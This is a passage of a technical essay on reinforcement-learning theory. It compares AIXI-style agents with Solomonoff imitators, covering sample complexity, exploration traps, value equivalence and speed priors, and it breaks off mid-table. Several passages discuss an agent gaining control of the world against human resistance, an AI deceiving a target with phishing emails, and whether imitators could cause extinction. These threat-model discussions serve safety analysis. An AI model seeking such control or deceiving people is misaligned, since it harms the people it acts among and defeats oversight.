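Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the number of timesteps at which an agent acts badly need not grow much faster than N, and that for some sets of models no agent can do much better. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, discounted by a factor of γ per timestep. The value of a policy after some history is its expected total discounted reward from then on, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. A policy is ε-optimal at a timestep if no other policy has a value more than ε higher. Its sample complexity is the smallest number Λ such that, with high probability, it fails to be ε-optimal at most Λ times, whichever model is true. Like the limit on a predictor's mistakes, Λ bounds the number of bad timesteps but not when they occur.

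The algorithm, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), starts with a list of N models. It works out the best policy for each model, then finds the policy whose predicted value differs most between models. If the highest and lowest predictions differ by more than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for about one horizon and compares the reward it collects with both predictions. The true value lies between the two, so at least one of them is off by more than ε/8.

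Rewards can be noisy, so a single test gives little evidence about a model. MERL keeps a running total of each model's prediction errors and discards a model when its total is larger than chance can plausibly explain. A model can be discarded for predicting too much reward or too little. Once the remaining models agree to within ε/4, MERL follows the best policy for the first one on the list. It may not have identified the true model by then, but choosing the wrong one would make little difference to reward.

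With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of timesteps at which MERL is not ε-optimal is at most of the order of

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{3}}\,\log^{2}\frac{N}{\delta\,\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

For a million models, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the first fraction is about a trillion, and the constants and logarithms in the proof multiply this by more than a billion. The lock takes far fewer tries because each try immediately gives a definite result.

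The factor N is unavoidable in general. Lattimore and colleagues show this with an example that has only four states. In one state the agent chooses among N actions. Each action leads either to a good state, which pays reward for a while, or to a bad state, which pays nothing. Afterwards the agent returns through the fourth state to choose again. One of the actions leads to the good state slightly more often than the others, say 51 per cent of the time instead of 50. Telling 51 from 50 per cent takes on the order of 10,000 trials, each trial lasts about 100 timesteps, and trials of one action reveal nothing about the rest. This gives a lower bound of the order of

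$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{3}}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

which matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors.

The theorem extends to some infinite sets of models. Two models count as close if every policy has nearly the same value in both, whatever has happened so far. N then becomes the number of groups of close models needed to cover the set, so details that never affect reward don't add to it. But Lattimore and colleagues also show that some sets allow no finite bound, including the set of all computable environments.

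A class of worlds similar to one Leike describes shows why. An agent earns half a point per timestep at a desk. It can also walk to a door, which takes a few timesteps and earns nothing if the door is locked. In one world the door is always locked. In each of the others it unlocks at some timestep k, and the room behind it then pays a full point per timestep. If the agent keeps checking the door forever, it wastes an unlimited number of timesteps in the world where the door never unlocks. If it ever stops checking, it misses half of the available reward in the worlds where the door unlocks later, from then on.

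### Why AIXI may never find out

AIXI has no rule like MERL's that makes it explore whenever its models disagree. It explores only if it expects to earn more by doing so. Its forecasts are guaranteed to become accurate only for the policy it follows. If π is that policy, ξ the universal mixture and μ the true environment, then with probability 1

$$V_{\xi}^{\pi}-V_{\mu}^{\pi}\ \longrightarrow\ 0,$$

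where V is the value of π after the history so far.

Suppose the agent can either pull a lever that gives 0.9 points or try a code on a lock. A wrong code gives nothing, while the right one gives 1 point every time the agent enters it. The agent knows all this except the code. A failed try loses the 0.9 points the lever would have given. With γ = 0.99, finding the code would gain the agent 10 points, but a given try has only a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. AIXI therefore pulls the lever forever and never learns the code, even though it predicts the lever's rewards perfectly.

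Leike uses a problem of this form to compare AIXI with Thompson sampling, a method that picks one model at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Here a Thompson sampler would try about half of the codes before finding the right one. Compared with an agent that knew the code, it would lose about 524,000 points while searching and none afterwards, whereas AIXI loses a tenth of a point at every timestep. The Thompson sampler would be ahead after about 5.2 million timesteps, but with γ = 0.99, rewards that far off have almost no weight.

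So AIXI can be the best agent on average and still never learn to do well in the world it is in. By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward when we average over all environments using AIXI's starting weights. In the lever problem, each of a million equally weighted worlds has a code that gives more reward than the lever, but trying a code helps in only one of those worlds.

Leike reports a theorem by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau showing that no prior that includes all computable environments solves this problem. The proof uses a world like the one with the desk and the locked door, except that a trip to the door uses up nearly the whole horizon. If AIXI kept making such trips, its forecasts would become accurate, and at the start of a late trip it would expect almost no reward. But it could always expect some reward from the desk, because the true world keeps at least its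 original weight. AIXI therefore eventually stays at the desk for good. If the door then starts to give a full point per timestep, AIXI never finds out and gets half the reward it could. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

A bad prior can stop an agent from ever learning to act well. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start from any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They construct a world that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this world about 1/ε times as much weight as the ordinary mixture. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows the policy, so nothing it observes in that time changes their relative weight. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that departing from the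 policy would end all reward. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, it expects at most 0.0099 from departing, so it will do nothing for ever if it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

Such a prior would hardly affect a Solomonoff predictor. Leike calculates that the universal computer behind the prior can run any ordinary program with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. A predictor that used this computer would therefore lose at most about 7 more bits in total, while AIXI might never recover. In Leike's example, an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior in favour of a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI does worse than random guessing. With a horizon of one timestep, AIXI predicts well because the threat of losing later rewards has no effect.

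The dogmatic prior shows that a guarantee for AIXI has to assume something about the prior. It doesn't show that AIXI would usually get stuck like this, because an ordinary programming language has no such threat built in.

### Exploring for ever

One remedy is to make the agent explore even when it doesn't expect exploring to increase its reward. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two goals for such an agent. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its value does so only on average over time. They prove that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

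Agents that explore at random can do better if their exploration is well chosen. An agent that tries something random with probability 1/t at timestep t may miss a feature of the world that appears only at timesteps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because on average it explores at only one of those timesteps in its entire life. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq, whose probability of exploring depends on how much information it expects to gain. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon stays bounded. However, Inq is not computable, and no computable agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

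These theorems concern only the limit. Leike points out that an asymptotically optimal agent can be lazy for any finite number of timesteps. The theorems therefore give no estimate of d, the number of further timesteps an AIXI-style agent needs after it has learned to predict people.

The same is true of a more recent guarantee. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI, which doesn't model its environment. For each possible action, it directly predicts how much reward it will collect over the next period. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random. With suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

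The theorem requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of its future rewards, which depend on how AIQI itself will act. This condition is called a grain of truth. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe a similar condition as hard to meet when several agents have to predict one another. Kim and Lee meet it with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult it.

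Kim and Lee prove that AIQI stays close to optimal after some timestep, but they don't bound how late that timestep comes. Their proof would be a poor source for such a bound because it requires extremely accurate predictions. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, AIQI acts at random at most once in 10,000 timesteps. The proof has to cover alternative plans about 390 timesteps long, which AIQI might follow only through a long run of random choices, so the argument applies only once the error in AIQI's predictions falls below about 10^(−1,600). AIQI may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

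### Traps

Exploration can also do permanent harm. Suppose an agent faces two buttons. One leads to full reward for ever and the other to none, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A predictor that watches somebody press a button makes at most one mistake about the result. The agent also makes at most one mistake, but if it presses the wrong button, it can never get any reward afterwards.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything over and over, because any course of action might lead to a better reward in some computable world. Any event one can name therefore either happens eventually or becomes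 impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer do anything that would destroy it. They prove a similar result for weak optimality. The proof assumes that the agent can't stay close to the maximum reward for ever, because an agent that could would no longer need to explore.

An agent in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Sample complexity, which counts suboptimal timesteps, has the same defect. Lattimore and colleagues admit that, for some unrealistic sets of models, the algorithm with the lowest sample complexity would go straight into a trap, because every action it took there would count as optimal. A small number of suboptimal timesteps therefore doesn't prove that an agent has learned to act well.

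Leike proves a better result for worlds that always allow recovery from mistakes. If recovering eventually sacrifices little enough reward and the horizon meets some mild conditions, the average reward that an asymptotically optimal agent loses per timestep tends to zero. For worlds with traps, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and, like HSIFAUH, asks for help according to how much it expects to learn. In the long run Mentee hardly ever needs help, but it is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor, who may be far from optimal. In a simple simulated world with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

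### When the code is in a manual

The lock takes half a million tries because reward is the agent's only clue. If the code were printed in a manual, the agent could read the 20 bits and open the lock on its first try, so it would need about as much data as the predictor. Reading the code rules out about a million other codes at once, and a less informative clue can be almost as useful.

| What the agent can observe | Tries needed |
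|---|---|
| Whether the lock opened | About 524,000 on average |
| How many bits of each guess were right | At most 21 |
| The code in a manual | 1 |

In the second case, the agent can change one bit of its guess at a time and see whether the number of correct bits goes up or down.

A manual helps only if the agent is willing to read it and try what it says. In the lever problem, suppose reading the manual takes one timestep. AIXI would give up the lever to read the manual and try its code if it thought the code had more than about a one-in-six chance of being right. It would not give up the lever to make even one blind guess. The idea that the number in a manual opens the lock is simple, so a prior that favours short programs would normally give it significant probability.

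MERL, by contrast, would gain nothing from the manual, because it discards models only when their predictions of reward fail. An agent that also discarded every model that contradicted the manual would need only one try. The upper bound for MERL is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent needs when its observations are informative. Lattimore and colleagues chose to judge models by their reward predictions because no history occurs twice in a general environment, so an agent cannot gather statistics about each situation separately.

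Learning to act can also be much faster when the same situations recur. Take a world with 100 states and 10 actions in each, where the agent can always see which state it is in. If each of the 1,000 combinations of state and action could work in two ways, there would be 2^1000 possible models, and the bound for MERL would be too large to be useful. But the agent can test each combination separately, and learning how one works rules out half of the models. Leike cites a bound for such problems that replaces N, the number of models, with the number of possible transitions between states, which is 2,000 if each action can lead to two states.

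This bound applies only if the agent can see the state. Lattimore et al. report that when part of the state is hidden, the number of timesteps can grow exponentially, even with finitely many states. A colleague's knowledge and intentions are hidden, so the favourable bound doesn't cover an agent that works with people. But the colleague may tell the agent what it needs to know, which would serve the same purpose as a manual.

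## Whether an agent must model people before it can act among them

According to Cohen's 2019 comparison of the two ideal learners, AIXI needs h timesteps to predict human behaviour and h + d timesteps to gain control of the world, with d much smaller than h. A Solomonoff predictor trained on what people do also needs h timesteps to predict them, and it needs no more than that to perform a task at human level, because it can act on its predictions. HSIFAUH, which calls on real people when unsure, needs about h as well. This section considers control of the world only as the hardest case of competence among people, since many of them would resist it.

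The claim rests on four premises:

1. An agent cannot model the world without modelling the people in it.
2. A predictor cannot model people without modelling their picture of the world.
3. The hard part of both tasks is people's strategic and social reasoning.
4. An agent that can predict people has little left to learn.

Giving both learners the same h also assumes that they need equally accurate predictions. Suppose an imitator of Anna needs an average excess loss of at most 0.01 bits per character, but an agent that works with her needs only 0.1. If a rough model of 100,000 bits has an excess loss of at most 0.05 bits per character, a Solomonoff predictor reaches the agent's target within 2 million characters. For the imitator's target, the earlier example with a million-bit model gave an upper bound of 200 million. These figures are invented, and both results are only upper bounds, but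 they show how an agent might act competently long before anyone had a good imitation. If h is the imitator's, d would then be negative, which Dai's main objections give reasons to expect.

### Modelling only what the task requires

Dai argued that an agent models people only in as much detail as its task requires, while an imitator has to model them in full detail whatever its operators want it to do. Cohen at first saw no difference, since an agent must model whatever matters to its goals and a predictor must model whatever matters to the sequence it predicts. But Cohen agreed that an agent needs far less data than an imitator to play chess, which doesn't require a model of people, and somewhat less to drive a car, which requires a coarse one.

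Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what a planning agent can leave out. Such an agent assigns a value v(s) to each state s and improves these values by working out what its actions lead to. For a policy π, one step of the calculation is

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

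where r is the next reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if this step always gives the same result under both. The agent can then plan equally well with either.

Suppose an agent wants Anna to agree to a meeting and doesn't care how she words her reply.

| | Formal yes | Casual yes | No | Chance of a yes | Excess loss per reply |
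|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's true probabilities | 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 0 bits |
| Model A | 35% | 35% | 30% | 70% | 0.29 bits |
| Model B | 50% | 8% | 42% | 58% | 0.04 bits |

Model B predicts Anna's replies much better, but only model A is value equivalent to the truth. If the agent could instead ask a colleague who agrees 65 per cent of the time, model A would correctly lead it to ask Anna, while model B would lead it to ask the colleague. An imitator would do better with model B. In an experiment in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), an agent had to fetch a key. It succeeded 97 per cent of the time when its model was wrong about irrelevant details, but never picked up the key when the model had a similar total error in relevant details.

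Grimm et al. prove that when a learner's capacity is too limited to get everything right, the model that makes the data most probable may fail to be value equivalent, even if another model within that capacity is. In their experiments on small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, agents that planned with value-trained models did better than agents whose models were trained to predict every transition, especially when the models had little capacity. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, works on a similar principle. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its model is trained to predict reward, value and policy, and never has to reproduce what the program observes.

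The more an agent has to plan for, the fewer details its model can ignore. A model of a world with 100 states and 10 actions contains about 100,000 probabilities, and Grimm and colleagues give a bound on how many of these remain free. If the agent may act in any way, that bound falls by 1,000 with each additional independent value function the agent must plan with, and with 100 such functions only the true model is left.

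This theory shows that an adequate model can be simpler than an accurate one, but it doesn't give the number of timesteps an agent needs to find such a model. It also assumes that the agent can see the state of the world, but Anna's intentions are hidden. Lattimore and colleagues' bound for MERL is about timesteps, and details that never affect reward don't increase it. Dai's objection is therefore sound for an agent with a narrow task.

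### What a broadly capable agent has to know

The first premise is stronger for an agent with many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who could query such an agent's policy could work out from it how the environment behaves.

They offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the agent will make Anna 100 offers, and its goal can be either that she accepts at most 60 or that she accepts more than 60. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and a capable agent will choose the one that is more likely to succeed. Repeating the choice with thresholds other than 60 shows where the agent switches goals, which reveals roughly how often Anna accepts.

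The theorem covers goals with up to n steps. It assumes that the agent's chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action leads to some outcome with probability P, the agent's policy then determines P to within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error in a probability of 70 per cent is at most 7 percentage points. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the error can be nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks but know little about how people react in rare cases. Richens et al. also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a world model.

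In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a fairly accurate model could be recovered even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the theorem assumes a finite world with fixed rules, which the agent can observe fully and in which it can get from any state to any other. A world with people in it fits these assumptions badly, because people remember what happened and some mistakes are permanent.

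*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. The agents' goals still refer to the true state of the world. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, even an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. For example, an agent whose goals concern only Anna's emails might not need to know her private thoughts, except where they change what she writes.

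These theorems support Cohen's first premise for an agent that has to achieve many different goals involving people. They don't cover an agent with a single goal, however difficult. They also describe what an agent knows once it is capable, so they can't show that the agent had to learn to predict people first.

### People's picture of the world

Cohen's second premise is plausible for the situations a record covers. To predict what Anna will answer when a customer asks whether the shop opens on Sundays, a predictor needs to model what she believes about the opening hours. It needs the actual hours only if they help it work out her belief. Cohen argued that an agent's task is larger because it must model a whole world, while a predictor models only a few people.

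A person's policy can also be harder to describe than the world it deals with. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a description of how to play well does not. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison in simple mazes, where working out which move leads from one place to the next is often simpler than knowing which way an expert would go. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) cites families of environments in which a circuit that computes the dynamics can be exponentially smaller than one that computes the best achievable values.

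This gap largely disappears for a learner with unlimited computation. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program can describe a perfect expert by describing the environment and the goal and then trying every plan:

$$K(\text{perfect policy})\le K(\text{environment})+K(\text{goal})+c,$$

where the constant c covers the planning procedure. To a Solomonoff predictor, a perfect chess player is therefore hardly more complex than the rules of chess. Anna's chess is more complex, because the program must also describe how she falls short of perfection. An agent that plays against the board alone can ignore her mistakes, but an imitator has to make them.

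### Strategy, values and quirks

Cohen's third premise is that on hard tasks, where people may notice what an agent is doing and respond intelligently, both learners have to model "the smart part of the human", including how people reason about a proposal and what makes them suspicious. Cohen suggested that this premise might be the crux of the disagreement. Dai granted it for the sake of argument but thought the imitator would still have more to learn.

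One of Dai's reasons was that an imitation has to reproduce people's values accurately to be safe, while an agent can be dangerous even if it knows little more than that people's values differ from its own and that they would probably oppose it. Cohen replied that small or moderate errors in an imitation's values would not be disastrous, because an imitation would have to be extremely inaccurate to have no concern for human life, and because people tend to pursue their goals lazily and with common sense. Cohen and Hutter later argued that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction, since no human has ever gained total control over humanity and an imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly.

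If this is right, a safe imitator needs less accuracy than Dai assumed, and its h is smaller. But an imitator with a low average loss can still make a rare, serious mistake, as the blackmailer example showed. So the accuracy it needs depends on whether the operators would catch such a mistake.

Dai's other reason was that an imitator has to learn irrelevant quirks, such as a person's typical slips or an image that happens to revive an old memory, whereas an agent can work out which parts of a person to model. Cohen expected most of an imitator's remaining errors to concern such quirks, because people's behaviour at work depends mainly on the task. If so, those errors would be safe to ignore. An agent, too, would have to learn the biases that nearly everyone shares.

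The predictor's loss counts every bit equally, regardless of importance, so its errors may not fall where Cohen expected. If Anna misspells a common word every day, learning this may reduce the loss more than learning how she handles a dishonest supplier once a year. But a Solomonoff predictor can learn one without giving up the other. Its K-bit limit also holds relative to a simpler model of Anna that treats her quirks as noise, so it will soon do nearly as well as that model on average, even if it learns the quirks much later. The waste Dai described mainly affects learners with limited memory and computation.

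Dai also compared how the two learners would deceive a particular person with a phishing email. AIXI could model the target directly and test messages on the model. An imitator would model a human trainer, so it would know the target only as well as the trainer does. Cohen agreed that AIXI would be much stronger at such tasks, but considered this irrelevant because the claim about the imitator concerned only human-level performance.

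Imitating someone experienced can also save data. Suppose Anna has spent twenty years learning which discounts her suppliers accept. An agent that sees her ask for 5 per cent can ask for the same without knowing how the suppliers would react to 10 per cent. An agent that has only watched the suppliers deal with each other still has to learn how they would respond to the agent itself.

### What is left to learn after predicting people

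Cohen gave no derivation for the premise that d is much smaller than h, which rests on the idea that a good model of the world can serve many purposes. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) applies this idea to robots that share the same physical laws. Let D be the data needed to learn the dynamics and R the data needed to learn the reward for one task. An agent that learns a single model for k tasks needs about D + kR in total, so the average per task approaches R as k grows. However, the paper assumes that D is much larger than R, so its result illustrates the premise more than it supports it.

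Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, compare a planner of this kind with an imitator. All the tasks take place in the same world but reward different actions. The planner explores the world and can score any outcome for any task, while the imitator sees only an expert's actions. For a shortfall of at most ε, the planner needs at most about

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes in total, for episodes of H timesteps in a world with S states and A actions. With C tasks, an imitator can need about HSC/ε. These expressions leave out constants and logarithms.

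If H = 10, S = 100, A = 10 and ε = 1, the planner's figure is 10 billion episodes, whatever the number of tasks, and the imitator's is 1,000 per task. By these figures, the planner needs fewer episodes only when there are more than about ten million tasks. Zhang et al. consider imitation the better method when there are few tasks and the world is large. They also stress that the planner's advantage depends on being able to score outcomes. If it had to learn each task's reward separately, it would also need more data for every new task. The imitator's bound assumes that the expert's actions in one task provide no information about those in another, which is far too pessimistic for a person like Anna, who brings the same knowledge and habits to everything she does.

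One of Cohen's own arguments suggests that d may be substantial. An imitator has to predict people only in the situations that occur, but an agent that compares plans has to predict what would happen under each of them. An agent choosing among ten messages at each of five turns has 100,000 possible sequences, and it will send at most one of them. The theory of value equivalence suggests the same. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), a model guarantees the best plan if it gives the right long-run value for every deterministic policy, including those the agent will never follow.

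These extra predictions don't necessarily require extra data. If a short program reproduces Anna's replies to the messages she has received, it will probably also predict her replies to similar ones. But the agent may have to experiment to predict her response to an approach unlike anything in the record, and in a world like the one with the lock, d can be far larger than h.

Dai asked why it should matter whether d is much smaller than h. Cohen answered that this part of the argument was a mistake and that d only needed to be greater than zero. The argument concerned a race between a cautious project with more computing power and a reckless one with less. The cautious project benefits if acting takes longer to learn than imitating, so a large d would help it.

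With this amendment, Cohen no longer needs the fourth premise, and the important question is whether d is positive, which depends on the task. By definition, d is positive if the agent must first learn everything an imitator knows about people and then something more, but it can be negative if the agent can succeed with a rougher model.

### Three kinds of task

In chess, an agent doesn't need to know anything about people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself, can in principle solve any finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An imitator of Anna's chess needs records of her games, so the agent needs less data about people than the imitator does, and d is negative. The imitator can still be ahead on tasks without people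 if somebody has already discovered something that is hard to find, such as the code of a lock.

Driving requires some knowledge of people, but perhaps not much. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes agents that learned to drive on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. They got through junctions without collisions but ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. *SPACeR* (2025) names this kind of divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

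A little human data can reduce the problem. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that between 30 minutes and 3 hours of human driving was enough to improve coordination with stand-ins for human drivers. The agents also practised for 20 billion simulated steps, so they needed very little data about people but an enormous number of timesteps if the simulated ones count. Cohen thought the main remaining difficulty in driving was predicting people in fairly rare situations. An imitator has this difficulty too, because a record of ordinary driving contains few such situations.

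Strategic tasks favour Cohen's claim most, at least when people can help the agent as well as oppose it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* points out that in such tasks self-play no longer guarantees good results with people, even with infinite computation. For example, agents that learned a cooperative game by talking to copies of themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Even in games without conversation, such as the card game Hanabi and a silent version of the board game Diplomacy, agents trained from scratch by self-play have done poorly with human partners. Adding a model of human play to self-play produced an agent that did well in a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with six people in each game.

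Dai pointed out that reinforcement learners reach human level in multiplayer video games before imitators do. Cohen replied that these learners can assume the other players are much like themselves, so they need little extra learning to model them. This advantage disappears when the other players think differently or are in a different position. The results from Diplomacy and Hanabi support Cohen's reply.

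An agent may not need to predict people as accurately as an imitator does in order to act among them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that some agents with strong results in Diplomacy, including ones that had started from human data, did not model human players well. An agent may need to predict which alliances people will honour, but not every move they make.

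Whether d is positive therefore remains open even for strategic tasks. If human-level performance is enough, the imitator probably needs less data when success depends on knowledge people have gained from long experience with each other, because it can copy what they do with that knowledge, whereas the agent probably needs less when a rough idea of people's reactions is enough to choose a good plan.

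## Computable learners and the meaning of equal resources

The theorems about Solomonoff induction and AIXI limit only the number of timesteps and allow unlimited computation between them. A real learner's computation is also limited, so which of two learners is faster can depend on which resources the comparison holds equal.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The simplest rule for comparing the two learners is to give them the same number of observations. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai proposed a stricter rule, under which the AIXI-style agent should choose its models of the environment from the same class of programs that the imitator uses to model people. Cohen agreed, but expected the result to be much the same for practical methods. A developer would more likely ask what each learner can do with the same chips in the same number of months.

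Suppose a safe is labeled with a 1,200-digit number, the product of two large primes, and opens when someone types in those primes. An agent knows this rule but has to work out the primes itself. An imitator learns by watching Anna, who has the primes written on a slip of paper.

| Limit on computation | Agent | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| None | Opens the safe without ever seeing Anna | Needs to see Anna open it once |
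| Each model must run within a second, but planning is free | The same | The same |
| One day of computation for everything | Cannot open it by any known method | Needs to see Anna open it once |

With unlimited computation the agent needs less data, because the number on the door already determines the answer. Dai's condition doesn't change this. A model of the safe only has to multiply two numbers, which is quick, and the slow part is the agent's search for the right ones. Once the search counts too, the imitator is ahead, because Anna's slip of paper saves it a calculation that nobody can carry out. (An agent that watched Anna could copy her as well, but it would then be imitating.)

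Restricting the class of models can also change the ranking. A class of programs might include an accurate model of Anna but no accurate model of her customers, suppliers and competitors together. An imitator of Anna would then have a correct hypothesis, while an agent running her business would not. In chess the reverse may be true, because a class can be large enough to contain the rules but too small to contain an accurate model of a grandmaster.

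### A sequence that takes 128 bits to learn and trillions of years to compute

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition from cryptography, in which a generator is secure if no efficient test can tell its output from true coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no efficient predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. A test or predictor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length.

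If a generator's program is 2,000 bits long (an invented figure) and its seed is 128 bits, together they make a program of about 2,128 bits that prints the whole sequence. A Solomonoff predictor therefore makes at most about 2,128 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. If the predictor is given the generator in advance, the limit is about 128. Each new bit then rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so only one is left after roughly 128 bits.

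An efficient learner gets about 500 million of the first billion bits wrong, and about as many of the next billion. The first few hundred bits contain all the information it needs to predict the rest, but it would have to find the right one of 2¹²⁸ seeds. A computer that tested a billion billion seeds per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.

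A similar case can arise in the record of an ordinary office worker. Suppose Anna logs in each morning by typing a six-digit code from an app on her phone, which calculates it from the time and a secret 128-bit key. Each code supplies about 20 bits of evidence, so a Solomonoff predictor given the app's method and the time needs about seven mornings to learn the key, after which it predicts every code. A neural network trained on a thousand years of Anna's mornings would still predict the codes no better than chance. So the ideal imitator's h is small here for a reason that doesn't apply to practical learners.

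More computation can reduce the data a learner needs, but not below K/b timesteps. For example, no amount of computation reveals the seed before the generator has printed anything. More data can make up for a lack of computation only if they are the right data. Further output from the generator doesn't help an efficient learner, but leaked bits of the seed do. Each leaked bit halves the number of seeds left to try, so after 88 bits leak, only 2⁴⁰ remain, and the same computer can try them in about a microsecond.

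### Structure that a limited learner can find

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner with limited computation can get out of data. They consider only programs that can calculate the probabilities within a time limit T, and choose the program P that makes the total description of the data X shortest:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is its expected loss when it predicts the data. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". Its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to a learner with that much computing time.

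Finzi and colleagues prove that a million bits from a secure generator with a random seed have time-bounded entropy close to a million bits and epiplexity close to a small constant. An efficient learner can do no better than treat the sequence as noise. An observer with unlimited computation finds only the generator and 128 bits of randomness in the same data.

A time limit can also increase how much there is to learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at board games through self-play, without human games. The rules and the learning procedure are both short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains very little information. Finzi and colleagues find this conclusion plainly wrong for any observer who can't repeat the training computation. The same objection applies to the claim that a perfect policy is hardly more complex than the environment and the goal. The policy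 has a short description because it can be defined as trying every plan, and a learner that can't do this has to learn many patterns instead. A learner that imitates an expert may therefore have far more to learn in practice than K measures.

The easiest way to estimate epiplexity is to add up, over a network's training, how far the loss at each point exceeds the final loss. The sum is the area between the learning curve and its final level. It resembles the total excess loss, which for a Solomonoff predictor is at most K, but it is measured against the network's final loss rather than the loss of the true probabilities. A stricter method, which trains one network on data from another, usually gives a lower estimate but ranks data sets similarly.

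Measuring one person's record this way would probably be a better guide to a neural network's h than the sizes of genomes and memories. But the definition limits only the running time of the finished model, not the time needed to find it. Data may have a short, fast description that no feasible training procedure would discover. The pseudorandom sequence with one fixed seed is an example, because the generator with the right seed built in is both short and fast.

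### Favouring fast programs

One natural way to make Solomonoff induction practical is to favour programs that run quickly. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a "speed prior" in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it together with a variant of their own, which divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

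$$S(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length.

The earlier argument for counting mistakes still works with this prior. Suppose that a program of K bits prints the first n symbols in t(n) steps. Its contribution to S is 2^(−K)/t(n), and every wrong guess at least halves S, so the number of mistakes m satisfies

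$$m\le K+\log_2 t(n).$$

If K is 1,000 and the program takes n² steps, the limit after a billion symbols is 1,060 instead of 1,000, and it keeps growing very slowly with n. Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for sources that involve chance. It has the same form as Hutter's bound for the Solomonoff predictor, but has a term of order log n in place of Hutter's constant. The bound applies if an efficient program can estimate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor.

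So a predictor can take running time into account and still need hardly any more data. But it is still impractical, because it has to find the fast programs among all the others.

| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
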